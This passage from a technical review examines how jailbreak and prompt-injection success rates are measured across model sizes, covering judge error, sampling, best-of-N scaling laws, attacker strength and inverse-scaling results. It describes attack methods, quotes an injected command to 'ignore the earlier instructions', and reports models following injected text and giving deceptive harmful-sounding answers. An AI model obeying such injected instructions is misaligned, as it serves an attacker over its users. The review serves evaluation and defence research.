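The usual remedy is to test only on requests that the model refuses without an attack. Souly and colleagues limited their benchmark to 313 requests that the leading developers' models refused, but a small open-weight model may not refuse all of them. Filtering separately for each model solves this problem, but the models then face different requests. A weak model may refuse only the most blatant ones, which may also be the easiest to keep refusing under attack. Using only requests that every model refuses gives all models the same test, but discards many of the borderline requests on which they differ.

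A single refusal is also weak evidence that a model reliably refuses. Llama 2 refused all 50 unmodified requests when Nguyen and colleagues sampled one response to each. When they sampled 100 responses to each, the rubric judge counted half of the requests as successes. Evaluators who filter requests by prior refusal should therefore sample more than one response to each.

### When two success rates are comparable

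Chouldechova and colleagues treat an ASR as an estimate of an underlying probability, and they give two conditions that together make comparing ASRs meaningful. The first, conceptual coherence, requires that the underlying probabilities be worth comparing. Comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one fails this condition, as does comparing one model's rate of attempts with another's rate of useful answers. The second, measurement validity, requires that the test prompts and the judge estimate those probabilities accurately.

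A judge can make two kinds of error. Its true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it recognises, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. If the true success rate is *α*, the expected measurement is

expected ASR = TPR · *α* + FPR · (1 − *α*)

In one of their worked cases, two systems are equally vulnerable and the judge is equally accurate on both, but the measured attack success rates differ by 14 percentage points. The judge's true positive rates (TPRs) and false positive rates (FPRs) below can be derived from the other figures.

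| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| TPR | 76% | 90% |
| FPR | 16% | 30% |
| Measured ASR | 46% | 60% |

Reporting a judge's overall accuracy is therefore not enough, even separately for each model. Evaluators need both error rates.

If the judge's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) are the same for every model, the measured gap between two models equals the true gap multiplied by (TPR − FPR). As long as the judge does better than chance, these errors shrink a trend but cannot create or reverse one. The judge in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a combination of several models, missed 16.4% of hazardous responses and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. If those rates applied everywhere, a model that never gave a hazardous response would have a measured ASR of 38%, and a true gap of 20 points would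 be measured as about 9. The benchmark's documentation warns against treating its absolute rates as precise, but describes the judge as stable enough to grade systems relative to a fixed reference. Those relative grades are reliable only if the judge makes similar errors on all the systems.

### How often judges are wrong

Judges vary widely in accuracy. Mu compared six on the same human-labelled responses, using the same underlying language model for the five that needed one. On a set of 400 responses, the best judge misclassified 5.8% of the failed attacks as successes. On a harder set without explicit refusals, a widely used judge from JailbreakBench was 85.5% accurate, but more than a third of the attacks it classified as successes had failed.

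*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results. It tested four judges against 6,642 human labels and found that they did only slightly better than guessing on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. People had labelled only responses that another automatic judge had flagged as harmful, which left out most obvious refusals. The result therefore applies to difficult cases, and accuracy over all responses to an attack would be higher.

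The study also reviews 2025 research on why judges fail. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that an apologetic opening alone could shift judges' preferences by up to 98%. Panfilov and colleagues described models that give harmful-sounding but deceptive answers, which the judge wrongly records as successful attacks. Either behavior could distort the trend between model size and measured robustness if it becomes more or less common as models grow.

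When successes are rare, false positives can make up most of the score. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) rescored 12 million responses from a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters. The success rate was 4.4% under one judge and 0.3% under another. An audit of the 20 hardest prompts found that almost all the successes recorded by the study's main judge were false positives.

### Judge error and model size

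Two studies suggest that judges make more mistakes when scoring small models' responses, but direct evidence is limited. *A Coin Flip for Safety* covered four models from 1 to 32 billion parameters and found the smaller models' responses slightly harder to judge. The models came from three families, so the difference may not be due to size.

Pal had one person recheck about 80 replies per model and used Cohen's kappa to measure agreement, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Within the Qwen2.5 family, kappa rose from 0.71 for the smallest model to 0.91 for the largest. These figures are imprecise, especially for the largest model, because its sample would have included only about six successful attacks.

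Incoherent replies are one likely reason. They made up 31.1% of the smallest Qwen model's output under attack and 1.4% of the largest's. As a stress test, Pal assumed the judge had wrongly counted all of them as successes and subtracted them from the attack success rate.

| Qwen2.5 model | Reported ASR | Incoherent replies | ASR after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 70.8% | 31.1% | 39.7% |
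| 7 billion | 51.2% | 12.3% | 38.9% |
| 72 billion | 12.6% | 1.4% | 11.2% |

After the subtraction, the fall between the two smaller models almost disappears, but most of the fall to the largest remains. The subtraction is deliberately harsh, but the human check does not rule it out. If half the rechecked replies came from attacked requests and half from unattacked ones, and the judge made no other errors, the subtraction would imply a kappa of about 0.66 for the smallest model, close to the measured 0.71. Judge error is a poor explanation for the whole trend, though. For the smallest model's true ASR to be 12.6%, a judge that flagged 90% of real successes would also have to flag about 68% of failed attacks, and kappa would be only about 0.3.

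Judge error also varies between models of the same size. Chang and colleagues audited 1,200 responses from 15 models with about a billion parameters each. Their judge was about 88% accurate overall but only 78% on the model it scored least accurately. Some of that spread is chance, since there were only about 80 responses per model. On harmful attack prompts, most of the judge's errors were false positives.

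The bias can make either small or large models look worse. Counting gibberish as compliance exaggerates the advantage of larger models, while counting only useful answers makes larger models look less safe. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack study in which a rule-based judge gave ASRs of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet. Anthropic does not publish parameter counts, but Haiku is its smaller line of models, so changing the judge reversed the apparent effect of size.

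### Rare failures and small samples

Even with a perfect judge, scores have sampling error. Souly and colleagues calculate that with 313 prompts, an average score is accurate to within 0.046 with 90% confidence in the worst case. That is precise enough to distinguish a score of 50% from one of 30%, but not to distinguish between two large models that both rarely fail.

Suppose that 6 of 100 attacks succeed against one model and 2 of 100 against a larger one. The difference is 4 percentage points, and its standard error is

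√(0.06 × 0.94/100 + 0.02 × 0.98/100) = 0.028, or 2.8 points.

An approximate 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from −1.4 to 9.4 points, so the larger model might be much safer or slightly less safe. An evaluator needs about 370 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 6% and 2%. Detecting the same threefold difference between 0.6% and 0.2% takes about 3,900 prompts per model.

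A model that sometimes fails can still get a perfect result on a small test. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a test needs 299 prompts to bring the chance of this below 5% for a model that fails 1% of the time. For a failure rate of 0.1%, the same calculation gives about 3,000 prompts. These figures assume that the prompts are independent, and a test with near-duplicates is less informative than one with the same number of independent prompts. For example, Souly and colleagues found that 24 of the 520 requests in AdvBench, a popular collection, ask for bomb-making instructions.

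Judge error makes rare failures even harder to compare. If a judge has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, true failure rates of 0.6% and 0.2% would be measured as about 1.5% and 1.2%. Detecting the difference would then take about 16,500 prompts per model, compared with 3,900 with a perfect judge. If the judge's false positive rate differed between the two models by even half a percentage point, the resulting error would be larger than the true difference between them.

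## The attacker's strength and number of attempts

Even with a perfect judge, the ranking of two models can depend on how many attempts the attacker makes. Suppose a benchmark has two attack prompts. A small model gives a harmful response to each with probability *p* = 0.10. A large model does so with probability 0.30 on the first prompt and never on the second. If any success in *k* independent attempts counts, the ASR is the average of 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* over the two prompts.

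| Attempts per prompt | Small model | Large model | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 15% | Small |
| 5 | 41% | 42% | Small, barely |
| 6 | 47% | 44% | Large |
| 10 | 65% | 49% | Large |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | 50% | Large |

A single attempt measures the average of the two probabilities, which is higher for the large model. A hundred attempts come closer to measuring the share of prompts on which an attacker can ever succeed. Comparing one model after one attempt with another after 100 would fail the coherence condition of Chouldechova and colleagues, but the table shows that even when both models get the same number of attempts, their order can depend on that number.

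The large model's advantage depends on the second probability being exactly zero. If it were 0.001, the large model's ASR would be 55% after 100 attempts, 82% after 1,000 and almost 100% after 10,000. Yet 100 attempts on that prompt would usually all fail.

Two sizes of Qwen2.5 chat model show a similar pattern in *Escaping Alignment*, which gives each prompt a "barrier" of −ln *p*, where *p* is the chance that one attempt succeeds. The fitted barriers have a mean of 3.07 for the 3-billion-parameter model (standard deviation 0.55) and 4.40 for the 7-billion one (standard deviation 1.76). These values imply that one attempt succeeds about 5% of the time against either model, but that 100 attempts per prompt break about 97% of prompts on the smaller model and only 63% on the larger. The larger model has more prompts that break easily and also more that almost never break.

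The study tuned its attack's strength for each model until the typical success rate was between 1% and 5%, so the tie at one attempt is not a finding. That tuning may also have affected the spread of the barriers. Still, on these fitted values, an evaluator would report no effect of model size after one attempt and a large effect after 100.

### Why repeated attempts follow a power law

Earlier experiments with repeated jailbreak attempts found that −ln(ASR) falls roughly as *a* · *k*^(−*b*), a power law in the number of attempts *k*. When ASR is high, −ln(ASR) nearly equals the share of prompts still unbroken. At an ASR of 95%, for example, it is 0.051, and the unbroken share is 0.05. Under a power law, each doubling of the attempts shrinks this share by the same factor. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) points out that this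 is odd, because if each attempt on a prompt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that the prompt stays unbroken is (1 − *p*)^*k*, which falls exponentially. A prompt with *p* = 0.1 stays unbroken after ten attempts 35% of the time, and after 100 attempts only 0.003%.

Their answer is that prompts differ. After *k* attempts, the survivors are mostly prompts with *p* below about 1/*k*, because the attacker has probably broken the easier ones. How fast the survivors dwindle therefore depends on how many prompts have a very small *p*. If the values of *p* are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average survival is

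∫ (1 − *p*)^*k* d*p* = 1/(*k* + 1), with *p* running from 0 to 1,

or about 9% after ten attempts, 1% after 100 and 0.1% after 1,000. Every prompt in this collection falls exponentially, yet the average follows a power law with *b* = 1.

More generally, if the density of prompts near *p* = 0 is *C* · *p*^(*b* − 1), then for large *k*

−ln(ASR) ≈ *C* · Γ(*b*) · *k*^(−*b*),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. Under mild conditions the converse also holds, so a true power law in attempts requires this pile-up of very hard prompts.

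Schaeffer and colleagues checked the explanation against earlier jailbreak data on 159 HarmBench prompts. On individual prompts, the decline was exponential for every model they examined. The averages followed a power law for versions of Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini, but not for Llama 3 8B, an open-weight chat model from Meta, whose ASR rose faster than any power law allows. The attackers had jailbroken Llama on all 159 prompts within their budget, so its distribution of per-attempt success rates lacked the pile-up near zero. If each attempt on even the hardest prompt has a 1% chance of success, the average chance of withstanding *k* attempts can't exceed 0.99^*k*, which is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000.

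Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this idea into a forecasting method. They assume that the per-attempt probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, *α* and *β*. For a large number of attempts *k*,

ASR ≈ 1 − [Γ(*α* + *β*)/Γ(*β*)] · *k*^(−*α*).

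The exponent *α* determines how quickly the attack succeeds on the remaining prompts. Two models might both have an ASR of 60% after ten attempts but exponents of 0.2 and 0.6. Under the formula, their ASRs after 1,000 attempts would be about 84% and 97%.

Feng and colleagues tested three automated attacks on two models with two judges. Their method used 100 attempts per request to predict the attack success rate after 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. A simpler method, which assumes that each request's true success rate equals the share of attempts that succeeded, was off by 12.0 points. It assumes that a request with no success in 100 attempts will never succeed. If larger models have more requests of this kind, the simpler method would exaggerate their advantage.

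### Exponential regimes and short lists of prompts

Two later studies disagree about what happens at large numbers of attempts. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, describe two regimes, which they call polynomial and exponential. Their formula for the share of prompts that survive *k* attempts is

1 − ASR ≈ *C* · *k*^(−*ν*) · exp(−*μk*).

If some prompts come arbitrarily close to perfect safety, *μ* is zero and only the power law remains. If even the safest prompt has a fixed chance of failing, *μ* is positive and survival eventually falls exponentially. For a 1% chance, *μ* is about 0.01.

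Halder and colleagues found that attack success grew slowly, as a polynomial in the number of attempts, when no adversarial text was added to the prompts. With adversarial text, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters moved to an exponential regime, while OpenAI's GPT-Turbo-4.5 stayed close to a power law. They attribute this to the strength of the attack relative to the model's safety training. The contrast doesn't establish a benefit of size, because it rests on two models from different developers with different training recipes.

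*Escaping Alignment* disputes both regimes. In its data the exponent never settled, rising from about 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000, as expected if the barriers follow a bell curve. The study fitted data from up to 100 attempts and extrapolated to 10,000. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, its estimate of the surviving share was typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with almost 2 for the Beta method.

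The study also suggests that the turn to exponential growth can come from the benchmark. A test has a finite number of prompts, *P*, so the average survival is a sum of *P* exponentials. Once the attacker has broken nearly every prompt, the hardest one dominates the sum, and the average falls as (1 − *p*)^*k*/*P* for that prompt alone. In curves recomputed on random subsets of the study's 400 prompts, larger subsets followed the smooth law for longer before breaking away. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the break came at about 100 attempts under a permissive judge and, according to the fitted model, at about 20,000 under a stricter one.

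This doesn't prove that the exponential regime in Halder and colleagues' results is an artifact. *Escaping Alignment* tested random changes to prompts, while Halder and colleagues tested adversarial text optimised to defeat refusals, and such text may well raise the failure rate of even the safest prompts. Testing more prompts would help to distinguish the explanations. The turn should move to a higher number of attempts if the list was too short, and stay where it was if no request is close to safe. Llama 3 8B needs the same check, since a list longer than 159 prompts might have included some that the attackers could not break.

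Comparisons across model sizes are especially prone to this problem. An attack can succeed on every prompt in a list against an easily broken small model while still failing on many of them against a larger model in the same family. Only the small model's curve then bends, so the two models seem to follow different laws even if both would follow the same law with a longer list.

### When the target is more capable than the attacker

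Many attacks use a language model to write prompts and revise them after each refusal, so their strength depends on that model. An experiment presented at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models. More capable models were better attackers, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Attackers that scored higher on social science exam questions also succeeded more often, which the researchers connect with persuasive ability.

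A trend with target size can therefore come from using the same attacker against every target. In an invented example, the log-odds of success are twice the amount by which the attacker's capability exceeds the target's. An attacker with capability 2 then succeeds 88% of the time against a target with capability 1, 50% against one with capability 2 and 12% against one with capability 3. If the evaluator instead matches the attacker's capability to each target's, the rate is always 50% and the trend disappears. Both results are correct, but the falling rate applies to attackers who do not improve, and the researchers suggest that humans may be among them. They also warn that better open-weight models will make existing systems easier to attack.

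Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, used the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to attack Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. After ten rounds, its success rates were 99%, 97% and 97%, respectively. These similar rates fit the capability-gap result, because the attacker was at least as large as every target. If the study had also tested the 72-billion-parameter model with the same attacker, a lower success rate could have been due to the target's better refusals or the attacker's limits. Repeating the test with a 72-billion-parameter attacker would help distinguish between these explanations.

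The capability-gap study controls for the target's family very well in one sense and poorly in another. Its scaling law predicts success against a *fixed* target as the attacker changes. Along any one curve, the target's family, size and safety training all stay the same. A simple version of such a law for attacker *a* and target *t*, with capabilities *c*ₐ and *c*ₜ, is

log-odds of success = *u*ₜ + *b* · (*c*ₐ − *c*ₜ) = (*u*ₜ − *b* · *c*ₜ) + *b* · *c*ₐ.

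Since *c*ₜ is constant along the curve, it is part of the baseline in brackets, and the curve would fit equally well if the target's capability had no effect. The curve is good evidence that better attackers succeed more often, but showing that more capable *targets* resist better requires comparing the baselines of different targets. Those baselines also reflect each developer's safety training.

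The number of pairs helps little here. If 25 attackers each face 25 targets, there are 625 pairs but only 25 baselines, and several of the targets may belong to one family. Comparing models within a family would remove differences between developers, but not the effect of any extra safety training given to the flagship. Such training is a serious possible confound. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker credits recent gains in jailbreak robustness to effort and investment, and sees no evidence yet that smarter models were the main driver. The speaker's team had still jailbroken every model it tested. The case that a fixed attacker inflates a size trend is therefore stronger than the case that capability itself protects a model.

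An attacker can also suit one target better than another for reasons other than capability. Feng and colleagues tested an attack whose developers had trained its prompt-writing model on Llama 3 8B. After 1,000 attempts per request, the attack had succeeded on every request to the closely related Llama 3.1 8B but on only 75% of requests to OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. A second attack, which plans its prompts by reasoning, succeeded slightly less often on the Llama model (98.7%) than on GPT-4.1-mini (almost 100%). *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) found success rates between 0% and 94% for 30 attacks on the same model in a common set-up. A size trend based on a single attack may therefore mostly reflect how well that attack suits each model.

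### Three ways to equalise effort

An evaluator who wants to attack every model equally hard must choose a measure of effort. The simplest is the number of attempts, which suits a hosted service that can limit queries or close accounts. Another is computation, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which suits an attacker who has the weights and a fixed amount of hardware. A third is the attacker's compute divided by the compute used to pretrain the target. This ratio shows whether the compute needed for an attack grows more slowly than the compute used for pretraining, a question that Howe and colleagues also pursue by comparing the compute of attackers and defenders.

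The three can each rank the same models in a different order. Running a model takes about 2 FLOPs per parameter per token, and pretraining takes about 6. The table assumes 500 tokens per attempt and 20 tokens of pretraining text per parameter. The numbers of attempts are invented. One TFLOP is a trillion FLOPs.

| Parameters | Attempts to break the model | Attack compute | Attack compute per billion units of pretraining compute |
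|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 40 | 40 TFLOPs | 333 |
| 10 billion | 100 | 1,000 TFLOPs | 83 |
| 100 billion | 20 | 2,000 TFLOPs | 1.7 |

The 10-billion-parameter model is the most robust and the 100-billion-parameter model the least when robustness is measured by the number of attack attempts. Robustness increases with model size when it is measured by the attacker's compute, but decreases with size when that compute is expressed as a share of the model's pretraining compute.

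The last column follows a simple formula. For *k* attempts of *L* tokens each, against a model with *N* parameters and *D* tokens of pretraining text,

share = (2 · *N* · *L* · *k*)/(6 · *N* · *D*) = *L* · *k*/(3 · *D*).

The parameter count cancels out of the share, so if all sizes in a family are trained on the same amount of text and produce answers of similar length, ranking them by share gives the same order as ranking them by number of attempts. The two orders differ in the table because the larger models were trained on more text.

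Ehghaghi and colleagues measured attack compute on real models. They report the average compute spent per request by the time an attack has succeeded on half the requests. The table also divides this figure by model size. If all three Qwen2.5 models trained on equal amounts of text, the result is proportional to attack compute as a share of pretraining compute. The gradient attack searches for a disruptive string, and the template attack wraps each request in ready-made text.

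| Qwen2.5 model | Attack | ASR after ten steps | Compute to break half | Compute per billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | Gradient | 99% | 20.0 TFLOPs | 40 |
| 3 billion | Gradient | 81% | 173.7 TFLOPs | 58 |
| 7 billion | Gradient | 73% | 399.7 TFLOPs | 57 |
| 0.5 billion | Template | 99% | 8.2 TFLOPs | 16 |
| 3 billion | Template | 98% | 13.4 TFLOPs | 4.5 |
| 7 billion | Template | 94% | 22.8 TFLOPs | 3.3 |

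They conclude that size protects these models well against the gradient attack, where the required compute rises 20-fold, and much less against templates, where it rises 2.8-fold. But the largest model has 14 times as many parameters as the smallest, so each pass through it takes about 14 times as much compute. This accounts for most of the 20-fold rise, and dividing by size leaves a factor of only about 1.4. However, the drop in ASR from 99% to 73% suggests that the larger model also resists each step better.

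For the template attack, dividing by size reverses the order, and the smallest model looks five times as robust as the largest. The reversal is probably an artifact of how the study counts compute. Its formula includes the judge, a model with 8 billion parameters that uses about the same compute whatever the target, so the judge makes up a larger share of the total for smaller targets. Without the judge, the formula above applies, and the order should be close to the order by attempts, which slightly favours the largest model. Including the judge is defensible, because an attacker who needs an automatic check on each response has to run one, but its compute shouldn't count as a property of the target.

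Work done in advance causes the opposite problem. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) argues for counting every component of an attack, including auxiliary models, and notes that a look-up table of finished jailbreaks would register as zero FLOPs. Template attacks appear to need little compute partly because someone else has already developed the templates. An attacker can also do the compute-heavy part on another model. In one test by Ehghaghi and colleagues, strings optimised on the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 succeeded on 15% of requests to Qwen3-8B, a newer and much larger model. The success rate soon levelled off, so more compute on the small model would probably not have helped much.

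A full curve of success against compute avoids having to pick one budget. Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026) plotted such curves for four types of attack on models of several families and sizes in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*. Attacks that rewrite prompts achieved more per unit of compute than those that rely on optimisation. A saturating exponential described the relationship, which in its usual form is

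ASR = ceiling · (1 − exp(−compute/*s*)).

Here *s* sets how quickly success approaches the ceiling. A model with a ceiling of 60% and an *s* of 2 has an ASR of 38% at a compute of 2, whereas one with a ceiling of 90% and an *s* of 10 has an ASR of 16%. At a compute of 50, their ASRs are 60% and 89%. A ceiling below 100% would mean that extra effort eventually stops raising the ASR, while a power law in attempts has no such limit. Over a short range of budgets, the two curves can be hard to tell apart.

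Curves also cross between models of the same size. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had received additional safety training. Against the attacker that rewrites its prompts, the ordinary model was more robust at small compute budgets and the safety-trained one at larger budgets, where attack success reached 98% on the ordinary model and 75% on the safety-trained one. The additional training made the model less robust to the gradient attack, which after ten steps had succeeded 67% of the time on the safety-trained model and 36% on the ordinary one. Robustness also varied between training stages of Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model. The template attack's success after ten attempts rose from 50% after the first stage of fine-tuning to 90% after the last. The same attack's success differed by only 5 percentage points between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models.

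## Inverse-scaling contests and trends that reverse

A trend may reverse just beyond the largest model tested, even when the metric, judge and attacker are fixed. The best-known examples come from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a 2022 public contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse, a pattern called inverse scaling.

Entrants submitted a dataset and a plot of how OpenAI's GPT-3 models of different sizes performed on it. The organisers then ran the tasks on other model series, including private ones from Anthropic and DeepMind, so a quirk of GPT-3 was not enough to win (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, *Inverse Scaling*, 2023). The models' training compute ranged from about 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOPs. "Larger" in this contest means more training compute, whether it comes from more parameters or more text. Of 99 submissions, 11 won a third prize and none won a higher one, partly because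 many entries did not show that the failures would matter in practice.

### The Prompt Injection task

One winning task directly concerns safety robustness. It tests resistance to prompt injection, an attack that places instructions in text the model is only supposed to process, such as an email it has to summarise. Each of the task's 1,000 prompts tells the model to repeat or capitalise some sentences and not to follow any instructions in them. The prompt then gives several worked examples, followed by a sentence that is itself a command, such as one to ignore the earlier instructions and list the seven dwarfs. The model should copy that sentence, and its score is its loss on the correct continuation, in this case the word "Ignore".

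Loss was high for the smallest models, fell until about 10²¹ FLOPs, then rose in every series. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the smallest models cannot do the task at all, that somewhat larger ones copy the pattern in the examples, and that still larger ones begin to follow the injected command. Among large models, two series fine-tuned using human ratings had the highest losses. This fits the explanation, because such training makes models better at following instructions.

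They call the result inverted-U scaling, because performance first improves and then declines. U-shaped scaling is the opposite, a decline followed by a recovery. The names are easy to confuse here because lower loss is better, so a plot of the loss for inverted-U scaling looks like a U.

The organisers also tested Anthropic's models at 15 points during training. The large models improved on this task and then got worse as training went on, while the smaller ones only improved. This is good evidence that the reversal does not come from comparing models with different training recipes, since each run has one recipe and a fixed number of parameters.

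The capitalisation examples had a flaw, however, because the sentences to be copied began with a lower-case letter but the final command began with a capital. A reader commenting on the organisers' announcement, *Inverse Scaling Prize: Second Round Winners*, reported that one OpenAI model gave the right answer with over 99% probability once the command also began in lower case. One of the task's creators replied that other prompts asked only for repetition, and doubted that the mismatch affected the overall trend. Separate results for the two kinds of prompt would show whether it did.

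### What a continuous metric rules out

Loss is a continuous metric, so a threshold cannot have created this reversal. But average loss can still mislead, because a few very confident mistakes can outweigh many good answers. McKenzie and colleagues point out that loss on this task could worsen because larger models become more confident in wrong answers. An invented example with two prompts shows how large this effect can be.

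| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct word, first prompt | 40% | 90% |
| Probability of the correct word, second prompt | 40% | 1% |
| Average loss | 0.92 | 2.36 |
| Average probability | 40% | 45.5% |

The large model's loss is more than twice as high, although its average probability of being right is slightly higher. McKenzie and colleagues therefore also plot the average probability, but they do not discuss whether the reversal is as strong on that measure.

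Figures for PaLM, a Google model series with up to 540 billion parameters, allow a rough check. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran the contest's tasks on four PaLM models. The table converts the models' losses on Prompt Injection into probabilities with exp(−loss). The last two columns show results when the prompt includes one extra demonstration of the whole task, with the correct answer.

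| Parameters | Training FLOPs | Loss | As a probability | Loss with a demonstration | As a probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | 0.3 | 74% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 8 billion | 3.7 × 10²² | 1.8 | 17% | 0.8 | 45% |
| 62 billion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 2.2 | 11% | 1.2 | 30% |
| 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 | 18% | 0.4 | 67% |

These converted figures are geometric means, and the ordinary average probability could be higher. For the 8-billion model's ordinary average to match the smallest model's 74%, its probabilities would have to be extreme, for example nearly 100% on three-quarters of the prompts and about 0.1% on the rest. That seems unlikely, but average losses alone cannot rule it out. Growing confidence could more easily explain part of the decline than all of it.

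### Declines that turn into recoveries

PaLM's largest model used more than four times as much training compute as any model in the contest. When Wei and colleagues included it, six of the eleven tasks showed a U-shaped trend, with performance falling and then rising as models grew. Four still showed inverse scaling, and one improved with size throughout. On Hindsight Neglect, where models judge whether a bet was wise given the odds, accuracy fell from 47% to 20% as size increased, then rose to 45% and finally 88%. Adding one worked example to the prompt made the trend U-shaped or flat on the four tasks that still showed inverse scaling.

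A trend can be labelled U-shaped even when the largest model does worse than the smallest. On Memo Trap, where the model must give a famous quotation a different ending, accuracy was 55%, 34%, 31% and 40% as model size increased, and Wei and colleagues count this as U-shaped. They count Prompt Injection without a demonstration as inverse, although its loss also improved between the third model and the largest. With four models per task, these labels can depend on a single result.

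The metric matters more on some of the other tasks. On Modus Tollens, a test of simple logic, accuracy fell from 100% in the smallest PaLM model to 0% in the second smallest, then rose to 58% and 76% in the two larger ones. The correct answer to every question is "yes", so a small shift in a model's preference for "yes" or "no" can change almost all its answers at once. The decline may be real, but its abruptness is weak evidence about the models' reasoning.

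The contest's selection criteria may also have made reversals more likely. The organisers rewarded tasks on which performance fell steadily across the available models. A task would have looked weaker if performance began to recover within that range, but it could still win if the recovery came just beyond it. Testing on private models guarded against quirks of one model series but not against this effect, because the private models covered much the same range of compute.

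### An easier task inside the harder one

Wei and colleagues suggest that each task contains a "distractor", an easier task that resembles the real one. Small models can do neither and answer roughly at random. Medium-sized models can do only the distractor, so they give the wrong answer more consistently. Large models can do the real task and ignore the distractor. McKenzie and colleagues illustrate this with a question about what a beagle is *not*. A model that can identify beagles as dogs but doesn't account for the "not" will choose "dog", and do worse than one that answers at random.

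In Prompt Injection, the distractor is the injected command. For a model that can already copy sentences, let *d* be the chance that it treats the sentence as a command, and *h* the chance that it then heeds the earlier instruction to ignore such commands. The chance of a correct answer is

*p* = 1 − *d* · (1 − *h*).

Suppose that over four model sizes *d* rises from 10% to 60%, 95% and 99%, while *h* rises from 0% to 10%, 30% and 80%. Then *p* goes from 90% to 46%, 34% and 80%. Both abilities improve at every step, but robustness falls until the fourth size, where *h* starts to catch up with *d*.

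If this is right, the smallest models in a family may resist injection only because they cannot carry out the command, and robustness will fall as they become more capable. It will recover only if models also learn which instructions take priority, and greater size alone may not be enough for that. McKenzie and colleagues attribute Prompt Injection to a different cause, a strong tendency from pretraining that overrides the prompt. They expected vulnerability to injection to keep growing because training did not distinguish instructions from other text, although they thought that marking the parts of the input separately might help.

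A similar pattern could occur with dangerous abilities. A reader of the contest announcement suggested that models' first attempts at deception might be so clumsy that people conclude the problem is easy to manage, until a larger model succeeds.

Wei and colleagues call their account speculative and did not test it, but some later evidence bears on the second ability, *h*. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The classifier distinguished instructions from text to be processed with an AUROC of 0.92 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), even when the formatting was misleading. Yet injected commands succeeded 46% of the time in one controlled set of tests. The model therefore seems to have the information it needs to ignore injected commands, but does not reliably use it.

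### Injected instructions in newer models

Two studies from 2026 nearly repeat the contest's test across model sizes, although neither uses the original prompts. In *The Curse of Helpfulness*, Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models a task such as translating a document that contained three stray notes resembling instructions, for example "Output as JSON". The notes imitate ordinary clutter rather than an attack. Among Qwen3 models run without step-by-step reasoning, the pass rate fell from 66% at 0.6 billion parameters to 38% at 235 billion.

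A response passed only if it met all five criteria, so the fall looks steeper than the change on each criterion, which could be as small as 92% to 82%. The direction of the trend is harder to attribute to the scoring, because two of the criteria concern doing the task and keeping the format, where larger models should have an advantage.

Su and colleagues also used a continuous metric, but it is less convincing than the one in the contest. They compared each model's perplexity (the exponential of its average loss per token) on bad answers and on good ones. The ratio of bad to good fell from 2.24 at 0.6 billion parameters to about 1.3 at 32 billion, so the bad answers became relatively less surprising. However, the bad answers came from the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and the good ones from Google's Gemini 3 Pro, so the ratio may have fallen because larger Qwen3 models write more like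 the 235-billion-parameter one. Using good answers from that same model would remove this problem.

In *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two documents better matched a search query, then added an instruction to the document each model had not chosen. One attack told the model to choose that document, and the other redefined what counted as relevant. The table gives the share of choices each attack reversed.

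| Model | Direct command | Redefined relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 15.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 61.2% | 38.2% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 95.5% | 91.6% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 99.1% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 99.9% | 75.3% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 99.6% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 95.7% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 90.0% | 98.2% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 95.9% | 95.4% |

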